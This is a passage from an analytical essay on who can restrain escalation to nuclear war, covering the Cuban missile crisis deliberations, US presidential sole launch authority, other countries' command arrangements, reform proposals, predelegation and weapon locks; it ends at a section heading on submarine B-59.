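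The chiefs had begun drafting a new recommendation before they knew about the plane. On the morning of 27 October, LeMay proposed a full air attack followed by an invasion, according to the State Department's notes. McNamara came to the chiefs' afternoon meeting and asked what they meant by an "early and timely" strike. LeMay said Sunday or Monday, within two days. When McNamara asked whether they agreed on attacking at first light, Shoup said no. McNamara said he would accept advice to strike "after a reasonable period of time" if work on the sites went on, but not advice to attack "now". The chiefs then agreed to recommend an attack by Monday 29 October unless they saw positive proof that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles.

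Taylor read this to ExComm that afternoon, and Robert Kennedy replied, "Well, I'm surprised!" According to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he was teasing, because the group had heard the chiefs' view so often. The president did not take up the invasion plan.

The forces for an attack were largely in place. Welch and Blight report that the United States had rushed some 100,000 troops and more than 500 combat aircraft to Florida. Taylor's earlier timetable allowed an invasion to begin seven days after the first air strike. On 2 November, he estimated that there would be about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if nobody used nuclear weapons.

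That was a bigger assumption than he knew. Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near the battlefield, which American intelligence never identified. They included cruise missiles 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantánamo. Analysts had spotted short-range Luna rockets that could carry nuclear warheads, but American policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there too. McNamara had put the number of Soviet personnel at 6,000 to 8,000, but there were more than 40,000. Taylor did allow for possible nuclear use in his November memorandum, and said the United States would answer with "overwhelming nuclear force" against military targets.

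Kennedy knew no more about these weapons than the chiefs did. He had resisted attacking mainly because of Berlin, and an attack would have been even more dangerous than he thought. This gives some support to his caution, but it does not show that he understood the situation in Cuba better than his generals did.

Some days before the plane was shot down, Kennedy had agreed to retaliate if this happened. In History News Network's *October 27, 1962*, Stern describes Taylor calling for an attack on the anti-aircraft site responsible and McNamara looking for an excuse to hit it the next day. Kennedy hesitated, asked for confirmation and went back to discussing Turkey. The chiefs also opposed a single retaliatory strike. LeMay, who still wanted the full attack on Monday, told Taylor that evening that a single strike would expose the country to retaliation, with "little to gain and a lot to lose".

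At nine that night Kennedy approved the call-up of 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel and 300 troop carriers, which the invasion plan required. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) also records him saying that if the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes the next day, the air force should destroy the anti-aircraft sites, once he knew the result of the United Nations' talks with the Russians. Although he had declined to attack that day, he might have attacked soon afterwards.

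### The Jupiter trade

The tape of 27 October shows Kennedy isolated over the missiles in Turkey. Fifteen Jupiters were there under a NATO agreement, and the Americans already considered them obsolete. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) transcribes Kennedy telling ExComm that to "any other rational man it will look like a very fair trade". He expected it to be very difficult to explain a war to people who knew that he could have avoided it by giving up missiles of little military use.

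Bundy, Rusk, Thompson, Rusk's deputy George Ball and Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, all resisted the trade. Their main objection was that NATO governments would think the United States was sacrificing an ally's defences for its own safety. Nitze wanted to settle Cuba before discussing anything else. Bundy thought they could simply answer Khrushchev's first letter, which had not mentioned Turkey. Taylor told the chiefs that evening that Kennedy "seems to be the only one in favor" of a trade.

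Others had raised the idea before him. McNamara had told the meeting of 20 October that the United States might have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy, and Stevenson had wanted to offer them at once. Kennedy was willing to discuss them only later, and only if the Soviets asked. The next day, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he said that the United States could consider supporting a United Nations resolution for the withdrawal of missiles from Cuba, Turkey and Italy. By 27 October the public Soviet demand had made the trade more tempting and more embarrassing.

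ExComm decided to answer the first letter with a promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy had doubted this would work, but Thompson, who knew Khrushchev, persuaded him to try it. The president then added a private concession. Bundy later described a short Oval Office meeting between Kennedy and eight advisers, where Rusk suggested telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey once the crisis was over. They agreed to tell nobody else. Robert Kennedy, who had argued against the trade, delivered the message that evening.

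Kennedy also used the generals to put pressure on Moscow. In his *Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Ambassador Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy had warned him at a meeting that the military was demanding that the president "respond to fire with fire". According to Welch and Blight, the White House never told Taylor and Nitze about the meeting.

Kennedy may have prepared a further concession. Rusk said in 1987 that the president had asked him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University. If Kennedy gave the signal, Cordier would pass it to the UN secretary-general, U Thant, who would propose the trade publicly as his own idea. Kennedy never gave the signal, and Rusk believed that only he, Cordier and Kennedy had known of the plan. The story depends on Rusk's memory after 25 years, but it fits what Kennedy was saying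 on the tapes.

### Khrushchev's choice

Khrushchev also had reason to fear that he was losing control of events. Soviet officers in Cuba had just shot down an American plane without his approval, and his ally Fidel Castro was expecting an invasion within days. In a letter written on the night of 26 October, Castro told him that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must not let them use nuclear weapons first. He wrote that this would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever, however terrible the solution. Khrushchev read this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike. After the crisis, he replied that such a strike would have started a world war, and Castro objected that he had been proposing it only if an invasion was already under way.

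Castro's letter reached Moscow in the last hours before Khrushchev announced the withdrawal. Khrushchev had been considering a settlement for several days, so the letter probably strengthened a decision he was already close to making. Like the chiefs' advice to Kennedy, Castro's advice was not binding. Khrushchev made the agreement without asking Castro, who was furious.

Khrushchev answered to the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, which could remove him and did so two years later, but in October 1962 it accepted his decision to withdraw the missiles. Moscow radio announced the withdrawal on the morning of 28 October, while the chiefs were meeting. According to the State Department's notes, LeMay had just asked his colleagues to come with him to see Kennedy, because Monday would be the last chance to attack before the missiles became fully operational. When the news arrived,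 he suspected a "charade" and still wanted to go. The others decided to wait for new photographs.

### Whether the advisers or the president produced restraint

One explanation of the outcome is that the advisory process was mainly responsible. Kennedy first wanted to bomb the missiles, but he changed his mind by the end of the week. During that week, McNamara proposed a blockade, others pointed out what might follow a strike, and separate groups worked out both options in detail. On 27 October, Thompson persuaded Kennedy to try a reply even though Kennedy expected it to fail. The psychologist Irving Janis later used the crisis as his main example of a group that avoided groupthink, the tendency to agree too quickly.

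The other explanation is that Kennedy kept the peace in spite of his advisers. He resisted the chiefs on 19 October, held off retaliating for the downed U-2 and pursued the missile trade against nearly everyone's advice. When he could not persuade ExComm, he bypassed it. Bundy wrote in his introduction to the transcripts that advisers could clarify the possibilities, but "the decisions must be those of one man".

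The first explanation fits the first week better. Without McNamara and Rusk, Kennedy might have had to choose between the attack the chiefs recommended and doing nothing, and he considered doing nothing unacceptable. The evidence for the second explanation comes mostly from 27 October and is easy to overstate. Advisers who opposed giving up the Jupiters did not necessarily want to bomb Cuba. Most wanted to answer Khrushchev's first letter, which was also a way to avoid war.

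Accounts differ on how much support there was for an attack that day. McNamara and Dillon later remembered a clear majority in ExComm for military action, and Sorensen remembered a "rancorous" meeting in which advocates of an air strike were gaining ground. Welch and Blight could not find such a majority in the transcript, where the supposed hawks speak rather little. Bundy heard no raised voices on the tapes. The recordings seem more reliable than what people remembered 25 years later, although they miss conversations in corridors, and people may have held back in front of the president.

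Kennedy's isolation would have mattered most if Khrushchev had rejected the private offer and insisted on a public trade. His advisers would then have had to choose between a concession they disliked and an attack that some of them had been willing to consider. Welch and Blight think Kennedy would have traded, and put the chance of the Americans going to war at "next to zero". That estimate looks too confident, because an attack on the anti-aircraft sites, which Kennedy had said he might order the next day, could have started a wider war without any decision about the Jupiters. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an earlier study of the Turkish missiles, concluded that it was impossible to tell from the documents then available what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had not retreated.

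Both explanations are therefore partly right. The process gave Kennedy an alternative to bombing, and on the last day he was willing to concede more to avoid war than most of his advisers were. But he could ignore the process whenever he liked. A president who wanted to attack could have excluded McNamara and Stevenson as easily as Kennedy excluded Taylor and Nitze.

### Whether Kennedy was the last barrier

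Kennedy clearly meets one condition for being the last barrier, because he could have let the attack happen. On 27 October he had the chiefs' written recommendation, a detailed plan and forces ready to carry it out, and he could have approved the attack that evening.

Some officials had opposed the attack before the recommendation reached Kennedy, though. The chiefs had agreed to it, but McNamara had told them he would not accept advice to strike immediately, and much of ExComm preferred to try diplomacy again. A week earlier the opposition had been even clearer. These objections were only advice, so Kennedy alone could refuse the recommendation, as premise 2 claims. But a less cautious president with the same advisers might have listened to McNamara.

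Nobody can be sure whether anyone would have stopped an attack once Kennedy had ordered it. Most of the officers who would have carried out the order wanted it, and there is no sign that any of them would have refused. Welch and Blight leave open whether McNamara would have passed on an order to bomb the anti-aircraft site if Kennedy had authorised it. But McNamara had himself talked about attacking the site, so a refusal seems unlikely.

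Whether Kennedy meets the definition also depends on which escalation he is supposed to have prevented. He comes close to meeting it for an American attack on Cuba, but does not meet it for a nuclear war, because Khrushchev and the Soviet commanders in Cuba would still have had to decide how to respond to an attack. His restraint also could not prevent every route to nuclear war. On the same day, without his knowledge, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

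## When one person may order nuclear use

Kennedy's advisers could not make him attack Cuba, but they could not have vetoed an attack either, which is the less reassuring side of premise 2. If advice is not binding, a leader who wants to attack is restrained only by his own judgement, unless someone down the chain of command, in a legislature or in an allied government obstructs him. American nuclear weapons are the most direct test of this, because presidents since Harry Truman have refused to make nuclear use depend on anyone else's consent.

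### A rule that began as a restraint

Truman had little to do with the order that destroyed Hiroshima. Knight-Boyle reconstructs the order from declassified papers. Under the directive of 25 July 1945, General Carl Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities once the weather allowed, and more as they became ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, approved the directive. Truman could have stopped the bombing but did not. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

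On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied by hand that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". The same day, Truman told his cabinet that the atomic bombing would stop. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. Japan's offer to surrender, which had just arrived, probably influenced him too. The first time a president asserted this authority, he did so to halt attacks that his officers already had orders to carry out.

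Congress moved the bombs from the army to a civilian commission in 1946 and let the president decide when the armed forces should receive any. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the military to have custody of the bombs. They had no locks at the time, so whoever held one could use it. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required" and did not oblige him to ask anyone first.

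Giving one man all the power was effective at preventing nuclear use as long as that man was reluctant. Once the Soviet Union could attack with little warning, officials came to defend sole authority instead as the quickest way to retaliate. For some decades, presidents also gave a few commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. In 1962, Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the president's, but that "history had given him this power."

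The legal basis for this authority is less settled than the practice. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle attributes it largely to policy tradition. This matters for reform because, if the power is constitutional, Congress cannot remove it by passing a law, as it could change a tradition.

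### How an order reaches the missiles

The president's part in a nuclear war usually begins years in advance, with classified employment guidance that sets out what the weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. Each new president either keeps a predecessor's guidance or issues a new version. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions. Planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, mostly at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict, which requires an attack to be militarily necessary, to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

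This work produces the strike options in the "black book", which an officer carries near the president in a briefcase known as the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use in a hurry, so planners simplified it. A military aide to Bill Clinton later compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also ask for an option that is not in the book. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that planners could put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, including a shortened legal review, but that a crisis would not leave time to design one with hundreds.

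If an enemy launched missiles, satellites would detect their heat almost at once. Ground radars could confirm the missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they were fired from. Duty teams at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning organisation, would assess the signals and bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably add the president immediately.

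Once the president wanted to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon would run a formal decision conference. The head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs might advise the president, if the command center could reach them and the president wanted to hear from them.

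The president would then choose an option and authenticate the order with a code printed on a plastic card, the "biscuit". The code proves to the command center that the caller is the president, but it does not unlock any weapons. The center would turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need to verify the order and unlock their missiles. Sending it could take as little as a minute.

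Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after crews received a launch order, and submarines could fire after about 15 minutes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Any two crews can launch all 50 by turning their keys, even if all six officers in the other three crews refuse.

Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the American coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, once the time needed to detect the attack, hold the conference and send the order is subtracted. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

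### Who wakes whom

In his 2017 Senate testimony, Feaver distinguished between situations in which the military wakes the president and those in which the president wakes the military. The procedure is designed for the first case, in which officers have detected an attack and need a decision before it destroys some of the forces or the means of commanding them.

In the second situation, the president contacts the command center and asks for a nuclear strike although no missiles are on the way. The same steps apply, but there is no reason to hurry. There would be time to argue about whether the strike was a good idea, but the procedure doesn't require anyone else to agree that it is. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "not designed to debate the decision".

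Former officials expect the people on the call to start a debate anyway. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first ask his own staff why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He would then ask whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake, the standard in published American policy. If not, he thought officers should stop and ask for more information, bring in other advisers, and refuse the order if it was illegal. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, was just as sure that a president could not start a nuclear war on a whim.

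They are probably right when there is no crisis, because an unexpected order would alarm everybody and the president would need many people's cooperation. But a request for more information is weaker than a right to refuse. A president who answered every question and still wanted a lawful strike would be entitled to one. Senior officials have sometimes tried to insert themselves into the process, as Defense Secretary James Schlesinger did in 1974 and General Mark Milley in 2021, but neither had the legal power to block an order.

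A president's order would be harder to stop in a war. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that there isn't much protection against "the president being erratic in a war". Officers would no longer find it strange for the president to ask about nuclear weapons, and a strike would be easier to justify legally. Weaver thought, for example, that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans could count as proportionate. Lawyers could demand evidence that the strike would have this effect, but no court would have to approve it, and launch crews would know almost nothing about the reasons for the order.

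This half of premise 2 therefore accurately describes the American rules for first use during a war. The president can overrule everyone in the conference.

### Who must agree in other countries

Governments elsewhere publish much less about their procedures, and what they do publish often leaves open whether anyone could stop an order.

Britain and France are closest to the American model. In Britain only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and the cabinet does not have to vote. Officers authenticate the order and pass it on, but the government has not explained what would happen if the chief of the defence staff thought the order was unlawful or insane. Under a French decree of 1996, the president gives the order and the chief of the defence staff ensures that it is carried out. Neither the French parliament nor the prime minister has any part in the decision.

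It is less clear whether Russia's president can order nuclear use alone. The doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 assigns the decision to the president, but the procedure Arceneaux describes also requires the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to take part. Both accounts could be true if the other two only have to transmit their part of the authorisation. It isn't publicly known whether the system would physically stop an order if one of them refused. A refusal seems unlikely, since the president appoints them both.

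China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Outside analysts generally expect an order to use them to come from the top of the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. They do not know whether he would need his colleagues' agreement. Xi has removed several of the commission's generals since 2023, so a vote of its members might not restrain him much even if the rules required one.

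India published an outline of its nuclear command arrangements in January 2003. Only the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice and carries out decisions. India also has a policy of no first use, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks. The government has not published how the Political Council would reach a decision, or whether the prime minister could act without it in an emergency, so it is unclear whether the apparent requirement for collective civilian consent would always apply.

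In Pakistan, the prime minister chairs a National Command Authority, which includes senior ministers and the heads of the armed forces. Pakistani officials have said the authority would try to reach a consensus and would vote if it could not. Formally, this gives several people a say, but the army has long dominated nuclear policy.

A constitutional amendment of November 2025 strengthened the army's position further. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff committee, whose holder had sat on the authority, and made the army chief also chief of defence forces, above the heads of the navy and air force. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command to run the nuclear forces. The prime minister appoints this commander from the army on the recommendation of the chief of defence forces. Field Marshal Asim Munir, already the army chief, took the combined post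 in December. The prime minister still chairs the authority. The government has not made clear how the authority would vote now, or what the new commander could do without its approval.

A second person's agreement restrains the leader only if that person can refuse and expect to keep the job, or is willing to lose it. Russia, China and Pakistan may therefore require more people to agree to nuclear use than the United States does without having a stronger check on the leader.

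### A vote of Congress before first use

Almost all the American proposals would restrict first use but leave the president free to answer a nuclear attack. The best known is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025. It would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. They argue that first use is obviously an act of war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

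Jonas and McWhorter (2023), in *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, answer that Congress may declare and pay for wars but does not control how the president fights them. They also expect partisan deadlock and leaks. Knight-Boyle writes that a ban on first use might interfere with the president's command of the forces in a war already under way. When Senator William Fulbright proposed a similar restriction in 1972, some of his colleagues questioned whether the Constitution allowed Congress to impose it.

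Whether deadlock counts against the bill depends partly on what should happen when Congress cannot agree. If the aim is to make first use difficult, a divided Congress that fails to authorise it has done what the bill's supporters want. Leaks are a more serious problem, because an enemy that learned of the debate might disperse its forces or attack. One suggestion is to let a majority of six congressional leaders decide. That would be quicker and more secret, but it would give each of those leaders far more power than an ordinary member has.

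Jonas and McWhorter themselves describe a constitutional framework that helps the bill's supporters. In a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who ordered a first strike in violation of a statute would be in that position. The courts might decline to rule, and certainly would not rule in time to stop the strike. But the statute could matter before any case reached a judge, because officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders and would have a clear reason to think this one unlawful.

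### A second official's agreement

Jonas and McWhorter would instead require the president to get the consent of the vice-president and the secretary of defense before using nuclear weapons first. The president would still make the final decision on the size and type of attack, and could still respond alone to a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally. They reject requiring the president only to consult advisers, because he could ignore their advice, as he can now.

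Knight-Boyle doubts that any two-person rule would survive a constitutional challenge. She also points out that a defense secretary owes the job to the president, and that the country might be unable to respond to an attack if the second official disagreed or could not be reached.

The danger of paralysis is much smaller if the rule covers only first use. The problem of independence is harder to solve. A vice-president is elected on the same ticket as the president but can't be dismissed by the president, and so has some freedom that a defense secretary lacks. The Iran decision of February 2026 gives a rough idea of how this might work. Vice-President Vance promised to support an attack he opposed, but his objection had no legal force. If the operation had needed his consent, he might have refused, or he might have given in to keep his place in the administration.

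### Certifying that an order is lawful

The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, which Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025, would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman proposed a similar rule in 2017, under which the defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president and the attorney general would confirm that it was lawful. Neither confirmation would be required during an enemy attack.

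Opponents expect disputes about when the exemption applies. If an enemy had missiles ready on the launch pad, or had attacked with only conventional weapons, an argument over whether the exemption applied could delay the order and confuse the people carrying it out. Jonas and McWhorter think the attorney general knows too little about military matters, and that the Pentagon's own lawyers are better placed to advise. Knight-Boyle objects that certification would in practice give unelected officials a veto.

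A fairly good reply to the last objection is that officers must refuse an illegal order under the present rules, so somebody unelected already has to judge whether an order is legal. Betts and Waxman would move that judgement from a few officers at a command center to senior officials with explicit authority to make it. They think relying on military disobedience "without clear legal backing" is unreliable and constitutionally dangerous.

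Certification would also not stop an order that was lawful but unwise. A law requiring it would help most against a president acting without any plausible justification, which Kehler and Weaver consider the least likely case.

### Deciding now and launching later

The fourth proposal addresses the risk that a false warning could mislead a president. Under a policy of "decide under attack", which Dumbacher describes, the president would choose a response when warned of an incoming attack but order the military to carry it out later. That would leave time to find out whether the attack was real and, if necessary, cancel the order.

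Dumbacher thinks the armed forces are unlikely to adopt such a delay because it could weaken deterrence and allies' confidence in American protection. An enemy might hope to destroy the land-based missiles, or the links between the president and the forces, before the delay ended. Supporters of delay reply that American submarines could retaliate after an attack, and that deterrence depends more on retaliation being certain than on it being immediate. The Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that the United States did not need to rely on launching while under attack, and presidents can already choose to wait.

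Former defense secretary William Perry and the analyst Tom Collina would go further and take land-based missiles off alert, so that nobody could launch them within minutes. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart properly after being switched off. He also feared that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. The second objection is more fundamental, since engineers could presumably design a more reliable guidance system.

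A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first could set an early launch time. Requiring a vote of Congress would not help a president facing a false alarm, because the bills either exempt responses to an apparent attack or leave unclear whether they are covered. A government worried about both first use and false alarms would need at least two reforms.

### The bills and the public

The Congressional Research Service lists several bills before the current Congress, including the two above. Another pair of bills would establish a policy of no first use. A weaker measure would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war has not been declared, but would not let Congress block the order. Dumbacher thought the first-strike legislation unlikely to advance and reported that few members had signed on to it. Bills that have not passed when this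 Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The public is more sympathetic. In a poll published in August 2023 by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61 per cent of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. But people can dislike the present rule without agreeing on a replacement, and the poll came well before the war with Iran.

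Knight-Boyle concludes, reluctantly, that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, and that only eliminating them would remove the risk. She is persuasive about retaliation, where most of the serious objections to reform apply. Her case is weaker for first use, because the main practical drawback of requiring a second person's consent is delay, which is much easier to accept when no missiles are in the air. The constitutional problem remains, but nobody has tested it in court.

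### The threat to Iran

On the morning of 7 April 2026, more than five weeks into the war, President Trump warned Iran on his social media site that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump’s dire warning to Iran*). The fact-checking site PolitiFact quotes him adding that he did not want this to happen, "but it probably will". He was demanding that Iran reach a deal and open the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf.

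The post did not mention nuclear weapons. But Vice-President Vance spoke around the same time of "tools in our toolkit" that the United States had not yet decided to use, and many people took this as a hint at nuclear weapons. The White House denied this on X and called those who drew that inference "absolute buffoons", according to Middle East Eye's *White House denies it is considering using nuclear weapons in Iran*. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns against nuclear risks, condemned Trump's threat the same day. Its statement, *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026), left open whether he was threatening a huge conventional bombing campaign or making a veiled nuclear threat, and called either unacceptable.

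Within hours Trump backed away and agreed to a ceasefire. On 23 April a journalist asked whether he would use a nuclear weapon against Iran, and he answered, "No, I wouldn't use it," Channels TV reported. He said the United States had already decimated Iran by conventional means, and that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon. He had said something similar at the United Nations the previous autumn.

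None of this is evidence that Trump considered giving a nuclear order, and he may well have wanted Iran to worry about one, perhaps to end the war sooner. The episode still illustrates sole authority, because nobody outside the administration could be sure what he meant, and only the president and his own staff could offer reassurance. The United States was also already at war, so officers could not have treated a question about nuclear options as unexpected.

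His assurance in April did not end the concern. On 26 May, Slovic and McDermott appealed to Congress and senior officials, arguing that he showed many of the psychological characteristics that might lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons. Such assessments from a distance are open to dispute, but the case for requiring someone else's consent does not depend on them, since the same rule applies to every president.

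### Smaller weapons and the president's reluctance

A separate dispute that year concerned which nuclear options the president would have. In August, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of Strategic Command, previewed a review of American nuclear forces. Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that the review would recommend more "limited options", which probably meant more types of tactical nuclear weapon, with shorter ranges and smaller explosions.

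Colby argued that if the available nuclear options were all enormous, using them could cause a catastrophe out of proportion to the stakes. He thought it more plausible that the political leadership, as the last check, would refuse to use them, but an enemy that expected this might not be deterred. Smaller options would make the threat more believable and, he hoped, give the United States a chance of managing the escalation that followed.

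On 24 November Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to Hegseth asking him to drop the plans. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes their warning that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as "more 'usable'", which would increase the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war. *ΗΠΑ* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that the senators want written answers by 15 December and a classified briefing. They also asked which studies support the idea that escalation can be controlled after someone uses a nuclear weapon.

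Both sides agree that smaller weapons would make a president less reluctant to use them, or at least seem less reluctant. Colby thinks this would strengthen deterrence, while the senators think it would remove a safeguard. No country has fought a limited nuclear war against another nuclear power, so the evidence on whether one would stay limited comes from theory and exercises. The 1958 plan for Quemoy gives the senators some support, since it began with small bombs and General Twining expected it to end in nuclear retaliation.

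Colby and Correll said that declared policy on when to use nuclear weapons would not change, but did little to indicate whether the new weapons would be for first use or for a response. Congress can refuse to fund the weapons, which is a firmer power than any it has over a launch order. It may not want to refuse, since the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill recommended authorising new tactical nuclear weapons that aircraft and ground forces could launch.

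## Delegated authority and shared keys

Under American policy, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, but pilots, missile officers and submarine crews would fire them. For much of the Cold War, some American commanders also had permission to use them without asking anyone. Premise 3 is that people who carry out orders rarely stop them. Whether they could stop an order or fire without one depends partly on who has permission to use a weapon and what physically prevents everyone else from using it.

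### Permission in advance

President Eisenhower adopted predelegation because he doubted that an order from him would arrive in time. In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to get a presidential order to its forces. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, he asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him wouldn't "use every weapon at hand."

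In April Eisenhower gave air-defence forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Knight-Boyle describes this authorisation as narrow, but Eisenhower soon went further. In 1959 he approved instructions that allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try. He had discussed a draft with State and Defense Department officials in 1958. He worried about giving officers too much freedom.

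These conditions depended on the commander's judgement of whether an attack was major and whether he could afford to wait. If nobody in Washington answered, he could not easily tell whether the capital had been destroyed or a telephone line had failed. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that if Soviet forces made a major move and a local commander could not reach the White House, that officer "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

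Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they still applied during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect a U-2 spy plane that had strayed over Siberia.

From 1957 to 1968, another set of standing orders, codenamed "Furtherance", called for a "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response would be automatic and would hit both the Soviet Union and China, so an attack by one could have led to the destruction of both.

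In October 1968 President Lyndon Johnson discussed these orders with his senior national security advisers, who all recommended significant changes. Johnson agreed. The new instructions required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only, and other amendments made the nuclear response less automatic.

Later presidents restricted predelegation further. The last known predelegated authority, which ended in 1992, allowed the commander of NORAD to use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend the United States or Canada under tight conditions, after repeatedly trying to reach the civilian leadership. General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually concluded that the risks of predelegation outweighed its benefits. Better warning and communications also reduced the need for it, because presidents could expect to give an order in time.

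Withdrawing permission did not always remove the ability to fire. Until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices to the system, crews of American missile submarines could technically launch after losing contact with the national leadership.

### Locks and second persons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. Until someone enters the right code, it blocks the electrical signals the weapon needs to arm. In the 1960s the United States began fitting these locks to weapons in Europe, some of which allied crews would have delivered. Later versions shut down after a few wrong attempts, so a thief cannot try every combination. The people guarding the weapon don't normally have the code. Higher commanders send it when they release the weapon for use.

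Two-person rules protect against misuse by someone who already has access. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each member of the pair must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for land-based missiles, both officers check an incoming order against authentication codes from a safe with two locks. They must then turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

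Codes and the requirement for a second officer can each stop a thief or a lone officer, but neither can stop an order from the president. The message carrying the order supplies the codes, and the second officer's job is to confirm that the message is genuine. An officer who refused to turn a key would not prevent the launch if enough other crews obeyed.

Predelegation removes the lock's protection because the commander must already hold the codes. A two-person rule still works as a check, but only if the second person is willing to disagree.

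### The pursuit of B-59

The best-known supposed test of a shared-key rule took place on a Soviet submarine on 27 October 1962, but it is doubtful that the submarine had such a rule.

Four diesel submarines had left Kola Bay, in the Russian Arctic, on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one nuclear torpedo. According to Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the torpedo's explosive power was about 15 kilotons, similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The American navy did not know about these torpedoes when it set out to find the submarines and make them surface.

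American ships and aircraft signalled to submerged submarines by dropping practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. Washington had told Moscow about this procedure, but it is unclear whether the captains knew. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, writes that the captain of B-59, Valentin Savitsky, had received the instructions by radio, but the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine commanders said in interviews that they never got the message. The signals may also have been louder than intended. John Peterson, who served on the destroyer USS Beale, later said his crew had packed hand grenades into toilet-paper tubes so that they would explode closer to the hull.

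By 27 October a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier USS Randolph had surrounded B-59. The submarine's batteries were almost flat, the temperature in most compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. Savitsky could not reach Moscow. That evening he surfaced among the American destroyers to recharge the batteries.

### What the officers remembered

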